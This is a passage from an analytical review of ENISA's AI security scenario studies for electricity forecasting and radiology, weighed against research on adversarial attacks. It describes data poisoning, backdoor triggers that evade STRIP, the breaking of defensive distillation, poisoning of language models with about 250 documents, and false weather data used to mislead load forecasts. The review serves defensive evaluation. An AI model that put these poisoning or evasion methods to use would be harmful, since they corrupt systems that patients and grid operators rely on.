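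A larger training set, covering several years of weather and consumption, would dilute the false readings. ENISA considers this worth some loss of accuracy as weather patterns shift, and it sees no harm to privacy because the stored totals are anonymous. But the supplier retrains its models automatically every week, so an undetected worm would keep adding false data.

The poisoning test is the weakest of the six. ENISA applies STRIP to the recurrent neural network by replacing a week of summer weather with winter weather, and suspects poisoning if the predictions hardly change. A model that always predicts 10% too much renewable output would pass, because its predictions would still change with the weather. ENISA also offers no such test for the consumption model, which attackers target through the infected meters.

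Encrypting data in transit stops an intruder from altering a reading on its way to the data lake, but an infected meter would encrypt a false reading. Using reliable sources helps more with the weather data. ENISA recommends drawing on several providers, so that the supplier doesn't depend on a single one that may be compromised, but warns that combining their data can introduce errors. It also suggests an annual audit of each provider, though a public weather service that gives its data away may not agree to one.

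Monitoring could fail too, because the supplier checks each forecast against consumption figures from the same meters. If the meters consistently report 5% too little, a forecast that is 5% too low will look accurate. The supplier could detect the error by comparing the meter totals with the power its plants delivered, after allowing for network losses. None of the 23 controls includes this comparison.

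The measures most likely to stop the worm are keeping the meters' software up to date, closing connections the meters don't need and making devices authenticate each other. All three are ordinary security practices and belong in Layer I.

False data can also do harm without any retraining. Suppose that *a* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.1 in the simplified formula. A false extra 1,000 MWh in today's consumption also adds 1,000 MWh to today's error, so tomorrow's forecast rises by 600 MWh. This is close to evasion, which researchers have used in experiments to mislead load forecasts, but ENISA doesn't list evasion among the ten threats. It covers part of the problem under compromised components, where an attacker breaks into a meter or a weather feed and changes the data.

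### Consent and anonymity at the concentrator

By default, the supplier collects one consumption figure per household per day, which ENISA bases on the supplier's legitimate interest. Hourly or half-hourly readings reveal far more about daily life, so the supplier may collect them only from customers who actively tick a box. It must store each consent securely and stop using a customer's detailed readings if they withdraw consent.

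ENISA acknowledges that many customers may refuse consent, leaving the supplier with less detailed data. It doesn't connect this with the design of the models, which are supposed to predict demand for every hour of the next day. Daily totals can't show whether people used power at noon or at seven in the evening. The supplier could estimate the hourly pattern from customers who consented, but they may not be typical.

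ENISA also claims that predicting demand would be impossible without the daily household readings, which seems too strong. The supplier has older methods it can use during an outage, and it could measure the total flow through each substation without knowing what any one home used. If substation measurements were good enough, using them would better fit the principle of data minimisation.

If the supplier does use household readings, the concentrator has to anonymise them. Each original record contains a surname, first name, address, meter number, telephone number and consumption. The data lake receives only the city and the combined consumption of everyone connected to that concentrator. ENISA cites EU guidance that anonymous data must not allow anyone to single out a person, link records about the same person or infer something about them.

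A total for 500 homes should pass this test, but a total for two homes might not, since either household could subtract its own use and learn the other's. ENISA proposes collecting data only in areas with many households. This protects people in remote places but leaves their consumption out of a forecast meant to cover the whole country.

Anonymisation also depends on engineers setting it up correctly. ENISA offers security by design, documentation, access rights and authentication as safeguards against forwarding raw readings by mistake. A simpler safeguard would be for the data lake to reject any record that contains a name or meter number.

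### What the scenario leaves out

ENISA notes that its scenario gives one supplier the roles of several organisations. In many countries, separate companies generate electricity, run the network and operate the market. Merging these roles makes the scenario easier to follow but removes some of the problems that a real company would face.

ENISA lists poor control of outside data processors as a vulnerability but sets it aside because the fictional supplier in its study uses no outside processors. A real forecasting team might depend on a network company for its meter readings and would need a contract stating who checks them, who anonymises them and who reports a security breach.

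The scenario also includes no electricity market, so it has no attacker who profits from trading. For example, a trader who knew that tomorrow's forecast was too low could buy power in advance and sell it at a higher price when the shortage appeared.

But a real grid has more ways to recover. Network operators keep reserves and can import power from neighbouring countries, so the missing 2,000 MWh in the example wouldn't necessarily cause a blackout. Several companies may also produce their own forecasts, which makes a single poisoned model less dangerous unless the companies all rely on the same weather service.

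Storage is another way to recover. ENISA writes that there was still no way to store energy on a large scale, yet the staff in its scenario use the dashboard to decide whether to store renewable power. Taken literally, the remark was already wrong in 2023, because pumped-storage plants, which pump water uphill when power is plentiful and release it through turbines later, had served national grids for decades. Large batteries have spread quickly since. It is still broadly true that few countries could get through weeks of little wind on stored electricity alone.

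Storage would reduce the harm from a single bad forecast, but the grid would still need good forecasts. A full store of 6,000 MWh could cover the example's 2,000 MWh shortfall for three hours. If the forecast was too low every evening, though, staff might not refill the store in time.

### The EU's cybersecurity code for electricity

Since ENISA's study appeared, the EU has adopted binding cybersecurity rules for the electricity sector. The European Commission's *New network code on cybersecurity for EU electricity sector* (2024) announced the first EU-wide code of this kind on 11 March. The code entered into force that June and contains minimum and advanced requirements, according to *Network Code on Cybersecurity (NCCS)*, a page from Austria's grid operator, APG.

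The code covers cross-border electricity flows. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1366* (2024) places duties on "high-impact" and "critical-impact" entities, meaning organisations where a cyber-attack could seriously affect those flows. National authorities decide which organisations qualify. Member States had until 13 December 2024 to appoint these authorities, according to Enlit World's *Europe’s network code on cybersecurity published*.

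The supplier in ENISA's study would very probably qualify, since a national shortfall could suddenly change how much power the country imports. Its forecasting system could then count as an asset supporting a process that affects cross-border flows. Whether an asset counts depends on the effect of an attack on it, not on whether it uses AI.

Authorities should be able to inspect these organisations on site, carry out random checks and audits, and demand evidence that security policies work in practice. The code also addresses attacks through suppliers, which would be relevant to the meters and software libraries in ENISA's scenario. Its risk assessments may be limited to cyber-attacks, which leaves some of the scenario's other problems, possibly including physical tampering with a concentrator, to different laws.

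The process takes years. The European Commission wanted network operators and authorities to begin with non-binding guidance. It also wanted entities likely to be classed as high-impact or critical-impact to start meeting the obligations voluntarily. ENISA helped develop the code.

### Is a forecasting tool high-risk under the AI Act?

ENISA treated the forecasting system in its study as high-risk. The European Commission has since interpreted that category more narrowly in its draft guidelines of May 2026, under which a tool like this would most likely not be high-risk.

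*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists three conditions a system must meet to fall into this category. It must be a safety component, its purpose must concern the running of critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply, and the organisation using it must have official status as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. A safety component directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm. Software that only informs staff or improves efficiency doesn't qualify.

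The European Commission applies this to several examples close to ENISA's scenario. It says a system that forecasts energy demand to optimise the grid isn't high-risk, because other systems handle the core safety functions. The same goes for an assistant that predicts consumption at national, regional or local level. It also excludes a tool that forecasts grid imbalances at 15-minute intervals from the high-risk category. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability and disrupt supply, but sees no direct link between the tool and the possible harm.

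This is consistent with ENISA's point that the models only assist, but it fits less well with a scenario where integrity is critical and no bad forecast is acceptable. The Commission's reasoning is sound if operators have independent protections and enough reserves. ENISA doesn't describe such protections in detail, so a real supplier would have to show it has them.

The difference between a high-risk system and one that is not can also be small. According to McCann FitzGerald, a system that detects anomalies to monitor grid stability or shutdown procedures is high-risk. But the European Commission excludes anomaly detection that only flags something for a human operator to check.

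The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) would not be binding even in final form, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date when the duties for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure start. Most of the technical standards for these systems were still in development.

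A supplier that stays outside the category still has to follow the GDPR, as well as the electricity code and NIS 2 if they apply to it. It would need to reassess whether it falls in the category if it let the forecasts directly control a safety function, such as disconnecting parts of the grid when the models predicted a dangerous overload.

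## What changed between the two sectors

Layer III depends on the idea that an organisation's sector affects how it should secure its AI. In *A multilayer framework for good cybersecurity practices for AI*, Polemi and Praça (2023) argue that realistic protection has to consider where a system operates, such as the energy sector, and what it does, such as monitoring smart meters. ENISA's two scenario studies allow a rough test of this idea because they follow the same method. If the sector matters, their threats and controls should differ for reasons specific to medicine or electricity.

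### Counting the titles

The contents pages of the two studies list 30 distinct controls between them:

- Twenty appear in both studies, with titles that match apart from the name of the system and trivial changes of wording.
- Two appear in variant forms. The electricity supplier should use reliable sources of data, while the radiology practice should use reliable sources to label data. The supplier should anonymise its data, while the practice should pseudonymise it.
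- One, on collecting and storing consent, appears only in the electricity study.
- Seven appear only in the medical study.

The threats overlap even more. All ten threats in the electricity forecasting study also appear among the 13 in the medical imaging study, which adds evasion, inaccurate data and an unsuitable training model.

This is only a count of titles, and some overlap is reasonable, since any organisation with servers and personal data needs passwords and a retention policy. Overlap was also likely because ENISA took the threats in both studies from its own earlier work, laws such as the GDPR, and desk research. Two lists from the same sources will look alike even if the sectors are very different, so the overlap is weak evidence that hospitals and power grids face the same dangers, and the differences should be more informative.

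### Are the extra medical controls medical?

Three of the seven extra controls come almost word for word from ENISA's 2021 general catalogue: adding adversarial examples, checking for bias and making the model resilient to its environment. The electricity supplier would probably need most of the seven too.

| Control found only in the medical study | Would the electricity supplier need it? |
|---|---|
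| Adversarial examples | Probably, since researchers have misled load forecasts by altering inputs |
| Performance monitoring | Yes; ENISA already describes it as part of the supplier's routine |
| Accuracy criteria | Yes, perhaps as a range of uncertainty around each forecast |
| Realistic testing | Yes; ENISA wants the supplier to test its models in real conditions before launch |
| Bias checks | Yes; ENISA tells the supplier to make sure its model is free from bias |
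| Checks on data processors | Only if it uses outside companies to handle personal data |
| Ethics committee and external audits | Less, because the models receive only totals for many households |

ENISA lists bias among the vulnerabilities of the forecasting system but offers no control for it. Both studies require accurate personal data and a suitable training model, but ENISA treats a failure to meet these requirements as a threat only in the medical study. Leaving inaccurate data out of the forecasting threats makes some sense, because a false meter reading wouldn't change the customer's bill in ENISA's scenario. ENISA gives no reason for leaving out an unsuitable model.

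The change to the control on reliable sources is more worrying. In its 2021 catalogue, ENISA told developers to consider how far they could trust the sources of their data, labels and ready-made models. In the medical study, ENISA narrowed this to labels, although the radiology practice builds on a downloaded network. In the electricity study, the control covers "unsafe data or models", with transfer learning as an example, although the supplier trains its own models. A radiology practice would therefore get better advice on this point from the general catalogue than from the medical study.

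### Comparing the ratings

ENISA rates each system's requirements twice, once for cybersecurity and once for the privacy of the people whose data the system handles. Three kinds of harm also appear in both studies.

| What ENISA rates | Medical study | Electricity study |
|---|---|---|
| Availability, for security and for privacy | Low, low | Low, low |
| Integrity, for security and for privacy | Critical, critical | Critical, low |
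| Confidentiality, for security and for privacy | Critical, critical | Critical, critical |
| Traceability, for security and for privacy | High, high | High, high |
| Damage to reputation | High | High |
| Phishing or targeted advertising | High | Moderate |
| A strong feeling that one's privacy has been invaded | Moderate | Moderate |

Nine of the 11 comparable ratings are the same. The difference in integrity makes sense because altering a patient's X-ray can lead to the wrong treatment for that patient, while altering a total for hundreds of homes harms the grid rather than any one customer's privacy. On ENISA's scale, "low" means that nobody needs to identify or correct a loss of integrity. But the difference probably wouldn't change what the supplier does, because the supplier has to meet the critical level for the same data anyway.

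ENISA doesn't explain why phishing is worse in the medical study. Perhaps a fraudster who knows about someone's illness can write a more convincing message than one who knows only an address. The studies also link phishing to completely different threats. The medical table links it to using data for another purpose, keeping data too long and an unsuitable training model, while the electricity table links it to compromised components, unlawful processing and unfair processing. Nothing about the two sectors explains this difference. The medical text itself says that compromised components can lead to phishing, so the difference comes from an inconsistent table.

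The contrast is more convincing in the test for whether a project needs a data protection impact assessment. Both projects meet the criteria of large scale and new technology, but only the medical practice handles sensitive data about vulnerable people, and only the electricity supplier meets the criterion of systematic monitoring.

### Three controls with the same title

Controls with the same title could still contain different advice for the two sectors. Such a difference would matter most in the three shared controls that deal directly with the model and its training data.

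**A more resilient model design.** ENISA recommends defensive distillation against evasion for the practice and bagging against poisoning for the supplier. The 2021 catalogue gives both techniques as examples under the same title, so the two recommendations are not really separate advice for each sector. ENISA also noted in the catalogue that defensive distillation works only for neural networks, which rules it out for the supplier's consumption model.

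The practice could use bagging as well. ENISA lists "model easy to poison" among the practice's vulnerabilities, but none of the 29 controls mentions it. If the practice trained five models, each on images labelled by a different radiologist, one malicious radiologist's false labels would affect only one model, and the other four could outvote it. With 2,000 X-rays, though, each model would have only 400 to learn from, so accuracy would probably suffer.

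**A test for poisoning.** ENISA recommends STRIP in both studies. For the medical model, the tester can express the randomness of the answers as a number called entropy. In simplified form, if a share *p* of the altered images comes out as osteoporosis, the entropy is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If the model gives each answer half the time, H is 1. If it gives the same answer for 98 of 100 altered images, H is about 0.14, which is low enough to suggest a hidden trigger.

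A forecast is a number, so it has no categories to count. For the supplier, ENISA relies instead on how much the predictions vary. Adapting the example to electricity made the advice weaker, because the 2021 catalogue describes STRIP as a test for classification models and ENISA doesn't explain why it should also work for forecasts.

Both studies also call this control "poisoning control in the training dataset", although STRIP tests the trained model. In 2021, ENISA had separated cleaning the data from testing the model.

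Of the three examples, the larger training set best supports ENISA. It leads to some loss of privacy for the medical practice and some loss of accuracy for the electricity supplier, and each study explains why.

### Text carried over from one study to the other

The phrase "energy consumption anticipation" in ENISA's medical study is left over from the electricity study, where the control on naming a data controller has almost the same wording. The electricity study's summary of controls mentions possible attacks on a "home assistant", a reference presumably left over from a different scenario.

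These slips are easy to spot and do little harm. The medical study also refers readers to sections 3.2.10 and 3.2.11 for advice on access rights, but neither section exists. The equivalent sentence in the electricity study correctly cites sections 4.10 and 4.11.

The electricity study says that its model doesn't directly use customers' data, which is roughly true because the model receives only combined totals. The medical imaging study makes the same claim about patients' data, but there it is false.

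Reusing text is reasonable when two systems need the same control, but someone has to check each sentence against the new system. These errors suggest that ENISA didn't do this thoroughly.

### Do the same threats "apply differently"?

ENISA anticipated part of this criticism. In the two studies' nearly identical conclusions, it writes that similar threats are unsurprising, but that they "apply differently" and their impact varies with the context.

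Parts of the texts support this. Poisoning comes from a dishonest radiologist in the medical imaging study and from a worm in smart meters in the electricity study, and the two call for different defences. The cost of a larger training set also differs. ENISA wants the medical practice to manage all logins centrally, while the electricity supplier has so many meters that they have to keep local logins. There is much less support for the claim that levels of impact differ, since most of the comparable ratings are the same.

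The differences in advice often have causes other than the sector. The choice between distillation and bagging depends on the kind of model and attack. The privacy advice depends on whether the organisation can add records together, which works for electricity readings but not for X-rays. The login advice depends on the number of devices.

A hospital that forecasts tomorrow's admissions from daily totals would learn more from the electricity study than from the medical one. The medical study would be more useful to a grid company that looks for cracked insulators in drone photographs. Either organization could miss the better example by reading only the entry for its own sector. Sectors still matter for laws, retention periods and special equipment, so Layer III is useful, but it would probably work better if it also sorted its examples by type of model and data.

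ENISA says that every instance is unique, even within the same scenario, so each company must carry out its own study. This is sensible advice, but it weakens the case for a sector layer. If a second radiology practice has to repeat the whole analysis, it can use ENISA's study as an example of the method, but not as a list of what to buy.

### What an invented scenario can show

Two scenarios are too few to isolate the effect of the sector when they also differ in the type of model, the data, the size of the organisation and the hosting. For example, the medical practice needs a control on outside data processors because it rents cloud servers. The electricity supplier runs its own servers and doesn't need that control, but a medical practice with its own servers might not need it either. A better comparison would keep the type of model the same across two sectors, or examine two different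 systems in one hospital.

Still, invented scenarios are useful for checking whether advice is complete and consistent. Anyone can search ENISA's tables and find a vulnerability without a control, or notice that keeping several years of X-rays conflicts with deleting them after two years. This takes few resources and puts no patients at risk. A scenario can also show a team that has never listed its assets what such a list looks like.

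But ENISA decided the facts of each scenario, including what the staff do. It can assume that a radiologist has enough time to label images carefully, or that operators will notice a strange forecast. Only a real deployment could show:

- how many wrong labels a second radiologist finds, and how long the extra reading takes;
- how often the concentrator's checks flag an honest household;
- whether operators notice a forecast that is 5% too low;
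- whether staff get around access rules when they are busy.

A deployment could also reveal problems that nobody thought to include. But a single hospital might go years without a poisoning attack, so testing a defence against one requires a deliberate experiment.

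## Experiments on the controls that ENISA recommends

Researchers have attacked models that use several of ENISA's technical controls, and most of their results were public before June 2023. Most of the experiments used standard collections of very small pictures: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object and animal, such as aeroplanes and frogs) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). Few of the experiments involved X-rays.

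### Adversarial training and accuracy

ENISA recommends that the radiology practice use adversarial training, which it says "does not impact performance or privacy". The usual method searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the model's error. This search slows training, but a loss of accuracy on ordinary images in the finished model would matter more.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, explained why making a model robust to attack might reduce its accuracy. In their example, with some numbers filled in for illustration, a model has one strong clue and 10,000 weak ones. The strong clue is either +1 or −1 and points to the right answer 95% of the time. Each weak clue leans towards the right answer by only 0.04, with random noise 25 times as large. A single weak clue is almost useless, but the noise cancels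 out across all 10,000, so their average is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.08 moves that average from about +0.04 to about −0.04, which makes the model nearly always wrong. The same shift hardly affects the strong clue.

A model that relies on the weak clues is therefore very accurate but easy to fool, while one that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that every model for this task faces the same limit:

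accuracy under attack ≤ 19 × error rate on ordinary inputs

The factor of 19 is 0.95 divided by 0.05. A model with 99% accuracy has an error rate of 1%, so its accuracy under attack is at most 19%. At 96% accuracy, the limit rises to 76%. More data doesn't raise the limit, because the limit comes from the task itself.

Giving up four percentage points of accuracy to avoid near-total failure under attack seems worthwhile only if an attack is fairly likely, because the extra errors would affect about four patients in 100 even if no one attacked.

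With real pictures, the effect of adversarial training depended on the amount of data. When Tsipras and colleagues had few training images, it made models more accurate on ordinary pictures, especially digits, because the altered images served as extra examples. With more images, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. Mixing ordinary images into the training, which is roughly what ENISA recommends, did not remove the loss. A practice with 2,000 X-rays might have few enough to benefit, but the comparison is uncertain because it starts from a network already trained on a huge collection of pictures.

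Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the trade-off into a setting that developers can adjust. Their method, TRADES, trains a model to minimise this sum:

error on original images + β × difference between the answers to original and altered images

A higher β puts more weight on resisting attacks and less on accuracy. The method was the basis of the winning entry in a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) reports that multiple studies had found a significant trade-off between the two by October 2022. It also covers evidence that adversarial training can make accuracy much more uneven between groups of data, so the practice should repeat its bias checks afterwards.

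More recent methods haven't removed the problem. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trained networks on a mixture of ordinary and altered CIFAR-10 pictures. The larger network classified 94.2% of ordinary pictures correctly, but only 48.3% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. Giving ordinary pictures more weight in training raised the first figure to 94.6% and lowered the second to 46.6%. In a smaller network, though, the same adjustment improved both figures slightly.

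The evidence from medical images is mixed. The background review in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) concludes that these methods usually reduce performance on unaltered images. The title of *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) suggests a possible reason. "Nonrobust features" are like the weak clues, and the paper uses TRADES to test how well models perform when they mostly have to ignore them. If such clues help to recognise a disease, a model that ignores them loses information.

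The best support for ENISA comes from *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026). The researchers tested a model that rates the quality of CT images to help choose scanner settings. Adversarial training made the model harder to fool and caused no statistically significant loss in its ability to detect and locate its targets. However, the test used five rounds of training and could have missed a small loss, and rating image quality is a different task from diagnosing osteoporosis.

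ENISA's statement is therefore wrong as a general rule, though it may be true for a particular model. The practice can check this by measuring recall on unaltered test images before and after adversarial training. If recall fell from 90% to 87%, the model would miss three more of every 100 patients with the disease.

### Defensive distillation

ENISA also recommends defensive distillation, which it describes as an adversarial training technique, although the method doesn't use any altered images. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, introduced it as a defence. It has four steps:

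1. Train a network, but divide its raw scores by a number T, such as 100, before turning them into probabilities.
2. Record the probabilities that this network gives for every training image.
3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities, again dividing its scores by T.
4. Use the second network without the division.

The last step produces most of the apparent protection. With the osteoporosis model's two scores, *a* and *b*, the probability of osteoporosis during training becomes:

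e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T))

When T is 1, scores of 2 and 0 give a probability of 88%. When T is 100, the second network needs scores of about 200 and 0 to reach the same probability. T is set back to 1 when the model is in use, and those scores then give a probability so close to 100% that a computer may round it to exactly 100%. Many attack programs of the time looked for small changes to the image that would move the probability, and they couldn't find any when it stayed at 100%. Papernot and colleagues reported that the success rate of attacks on one network fell from 95% to less than 0.5%.

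In July 2016, less than a year after the defence was proposed, Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke it in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They slightly modified a standard attack to correct for the inflated scores. The modified attack fooled a distilled digit-reading network on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, presented three stronger attacks, each using a different measure of how much an image changes. All three succeeded against distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 on every image tested. They needed to change the images about as much as they did for unprotected networks, and none took more than a few minutes per image. Carlini and Wagner also confirmed the explanation above for why the older programs had missed weaknesses that remained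 after distillation. By one measure, the average size of a network's scores rose from 5.8 to 482 after distillation with T at 100.

Images prepared on an unprotected network also fooled distilled networks. This matters for the radiology practice because an attacker could download the network it builds on and use it to prepare such images.

In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) replied that distillation does stop two earlier attacks, and Carlini and Wagner's results agree. But an attacker can use their newer attack instead. ENISA recommended distillation almost seven years after these results appeared, and its study doesn't mention them.

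### STRIP and hidden triggers

An attacker could realistically plant a backdoor in an X-ray model. In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) planted one in a model that identifies diseases on chest X-rays. They did this by adding images with a few altered pixels to the training data, without interfering with the training itself. The model still reached an AUROC of up to 0.85 on clean images, meaning that it ranked a diseased image above a healthy one about 85% of the time, so ordinary accuracy tests could easily have missed the backdoor.

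*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a test to catch images that carry a trigger. The program blends each incoming image with, say, 100 other images and gives the blends to the model. It then calculates the entropy of the model's probabilities for each blend and raises an alarm if the average entropy is too low. To set the alarm level, the user runs clean images through the test and chooses how many false alarms to accept.

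Gao and colleagues first ran five tests of STRIP on digits, CIFAR-10 pictures and traffic signs, each with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images. With the false alarm rate set at 1%, STRIP detected every triggered image in four tests and missed 1.85% in the fifth. The check was fast. For traffic signs, ten blends were enough, and the check added about six milliseconds to a prediction time of nearly five.

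All of this happens while the model is in use. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) also lists STRIP among the techniques for use after deployment, but ENISA tells the practice to run it "during the training phase" to make sure that only healthy models go into production. STRIP can't reveal a trigger that isn't in any of the images. If an attacker had planted a backdoor in the downloaded network, the practice's own X-rays wouldn't contain the trigger, so they would all look normal and the practice would approve the model.

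ENISA's version might work if the poisoned X-rays were in the practice's own training set, because each would carry the trigger. Gao and colleagues didn't test this use, since they assumed the attacker would never hand over the poisoned training data.

Other methods fit the job better. Activation clustering, a method from 2018, compares the activity that images with the same label cause inside the network. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines it with a second method in a free program and evaluates the program on small chest X-rays, with 1%, 5% or 10% of the training images poisoned. The program needs the training set and access to the inside of the model, both of which the practice has. However, the trigger in this experiment was a bright square in a corner, so the experiment provides little evidence about subtler ones.

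STRIP did less well when other researchers tested it. In *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), it detected 96% of triggered CIFAR-10 images but only 74% of traffic signs and 63% of clothing pictures. In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021), it detected 82% or 89% of images with a simple trigger, depending on how the researchers had planted the backdoor. The detection rate fell sharply when the trigger resembled a photo filter.

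Attackers can also design triggers to avoid the test. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that STRIP isn't effective against triggers that work only on certain categories of image. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) gave every image its own trigger. Blending the image with another one breaks the match between image and trigger, so the model becomes as uncertain as one without a backdoor. In *FIBA* (2021), a study of backdoors in skin, CT and endoscopy images, STRIP easily detected visible triggers but missed invisible ones. The attack in *Not All Prompts Are Secure* (2024) got more than 95% of its triggered images past STRIP on each of four datasets.

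All but the last of these results were available to ENISA in 2023. The practice could still use STRIP, which takes little compute, to check for crude triggers, provided it checked every new X-ray. Gao and colleagues tested it only on image classifiers, so their results don't support its use on the electricity supplier's forecasts.

### Does a larger training set dilute the poison?

ENISA's advice to collect several years of data assumes that the poisoned share of the data matters more than the number of poisoned examples.

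Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 100 documents the attack failed, but 250 were enough at every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, which were trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

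Since the larger datasets were mostly paired with larger models, which may learn faster from a few examples, this result alone doesn't show that dilution fails. A second experiment is closer to ENISA's advice because the model stayed the same. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion parameters and increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the hundredfold increase in clean examples had very little effect.

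They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one kind of backdoor, but they didn't test whether backdoors survive the full training of a commercial assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) provides some evidence on this by putting poisoned models through three further stages of training. With one type of poisoned text, the attack's success rate in a model with 4 billion parameters rose from 1.1% to 12.5%, though with a wide spread. In a model with 600 million parameters, it fell from 3.1% to 1.3%. Developers therefore can't rely on later training to remove a backdoor.

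It is less clear what this means for a small image model, because none of the image experiments above kept the number of poisoned images fixed while adding clean ones. Gao and colleagues, for instance, planted a backdoor with 600 poisoned images in a set of 50,000 digits but didn't repeat the attack with a larger set.

The figure of 250 almost certainly doesn't apply here. It would be an eighth of a collection of 2,000 X-rays, which is not a small share. Small image models also train on the same images many times (125 times in Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments), so a poisoned image has many chances to influence the model.

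But the main reason to doubt dilution probably does apply to images with triggers. Clean X-rays don't contain the trigger, so adding a thousand more doesn't teach the model to ignore it. More data should help against false labels without a trigger. If a radiologist labels some diseased bones as normal, correctly labelled images of similar bones contradict those labels.

The two scenario studies leave out the warning in ENISA's 2021 catalogue that dilution helps less against backdoors.

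### Misleading a forecast through the weather

ENISA's electricity study doesn't list evasion as a threat, but Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) had already demonstrated it on forecasts of electricity demand in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*. They trained three kinds of neural network on Swiss electricity demand and weather forecasts from January 2015 to May 2017. They then simulated an attacker who could alter the temperature data from an outside weather service but couldn't see inside the forecasting model.

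The experiments tested two versions of the attack. In one, the attacker has a copy of the training data and practises on a substitute model. In the other, the attacker sends queries to the real model and watches how the forecast changes. The table shows the average forecasting error when the attacker can change temperatures by up to 4°F (about 2°C).

| Model | No attack | Attack with a substitute model | Attack with queries |
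|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM (a recurrent network with a longer memory) | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

A 1°F change in temperature moved the recurrent network's forecast by more than 500 megawatts (MW) at some hours, when normal demand was between 6,500 and 9,500 MW. A 5°F change moved it by more than 1,200 MW, yet the altered temperatures still looked plausible. In a follow-up, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019), the query method alone produced changes of the same size.

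Chen and colleagues then simulated a grid with seven generators that relied on the false forecasts. When the attacker pushed forecasts down, operators scheduled too few generators. Over 70 simulated days, they had to cut off some customers on 19 to 22 days, depending on the attack. On at least 60 days, the generators couldn't change their output fast enough to follow demand. Pushing forecasts up was less harmful, but on some days it added four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000, or roughly a fifth of a normal day's cost.

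Blackouts were much easier to cause on the simulated grid than on a real one. The simulated grid kept a reserve of only 3% of forecast demand, a few hundred megawatts at most, and couldn't import electricity. The forecasting errors are therefore better evidence than the number of blackouts. The attacker practised on exactly the data used to train the target model, which Chen and colleagues say may have made the first attack more successful.

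The results don't apply equally to both of the supplier's models. ENISA's consumption model learns from past consumption, the calendar and population data, but not temperature, so this attack wouldn't affect it. A real supplier would probably want to include temperature, though, since people use more power for heating and cooling in extreme weather. ENISA's model for renewable output is more exposed because it is a recurrent network and depends on outside weather data. Chen and colleagues didn't test forecasts of wind and solar power, but they expected their methods to work on any model whose output is sensitive to its inputs.

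ENISA recommends one measure that should help, comparing several weather services. If three services forecast 50°F, 51°F and 55°F, a supplier that uses the middle value can ignore a false forecast from any one of them. ENISA presents this as a defence against poisoning, but it would protect tomorrow's inputs just as well.

*Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) proposes another option, adversarial training, as a defence against a different attack on forecasts. The paper appeared five months before ENISA's study.

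### From the laboratory to a hospital or a grid

On this evidence, the radiology practice should drop defensive distillation. Adversarial training is worth keeping if recall on ordinary X-rays stays high enough. The practice should use STRIP at run time and scan the training set separately for triggers. A larger training set is a reasonable defence against scattered false labels but a poor one against a backdoor. The electricity supplier should add evasion to its list of threats and prioritise the comparison of weather services.

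Laboratory results don't show how much of a burden these controls would be in daily work. A practice that takes 20,000 X-rays a year and runs STRIP with a 1% false alarm rate would get about 200 false alarms. If a single triggered image arrived that year, its alarm would be one of about 201, and by then the staff might have stopped checking alarms carefully. Tests on pictures 32 pixels wide are also weak evidence of detection rates on X-rays, even X-rays that the practice has shrunk.

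The experiments also leave out the radiologists and grid operators, who might notice a wrong result before it did harm. The error rates may therefore overstate the damage an attack would do.

Most of the attackers in these experiments also start with access that a real attacker would have to obtain. Carlini and Wagner assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model, Nwadike and colleagues one who could add images to the training data, and Chen and colleagues one who could alter the weather feed. How hard this access is to get depends mostly on the ordinary security measures in Layer I, which none of these experiments tested.

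## What national authorities reported, and what they enforce now

National competent authorities in the EU are responsible for checking that organisations use good security controls. Polemi and Praça surveyed these authorities about what they required for AI security, how they enforced it, and whether any country had begun to apply parts of the proposed AI Act. They concluded that the authorities' readiness was low.

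### Thirty questions and ten replies

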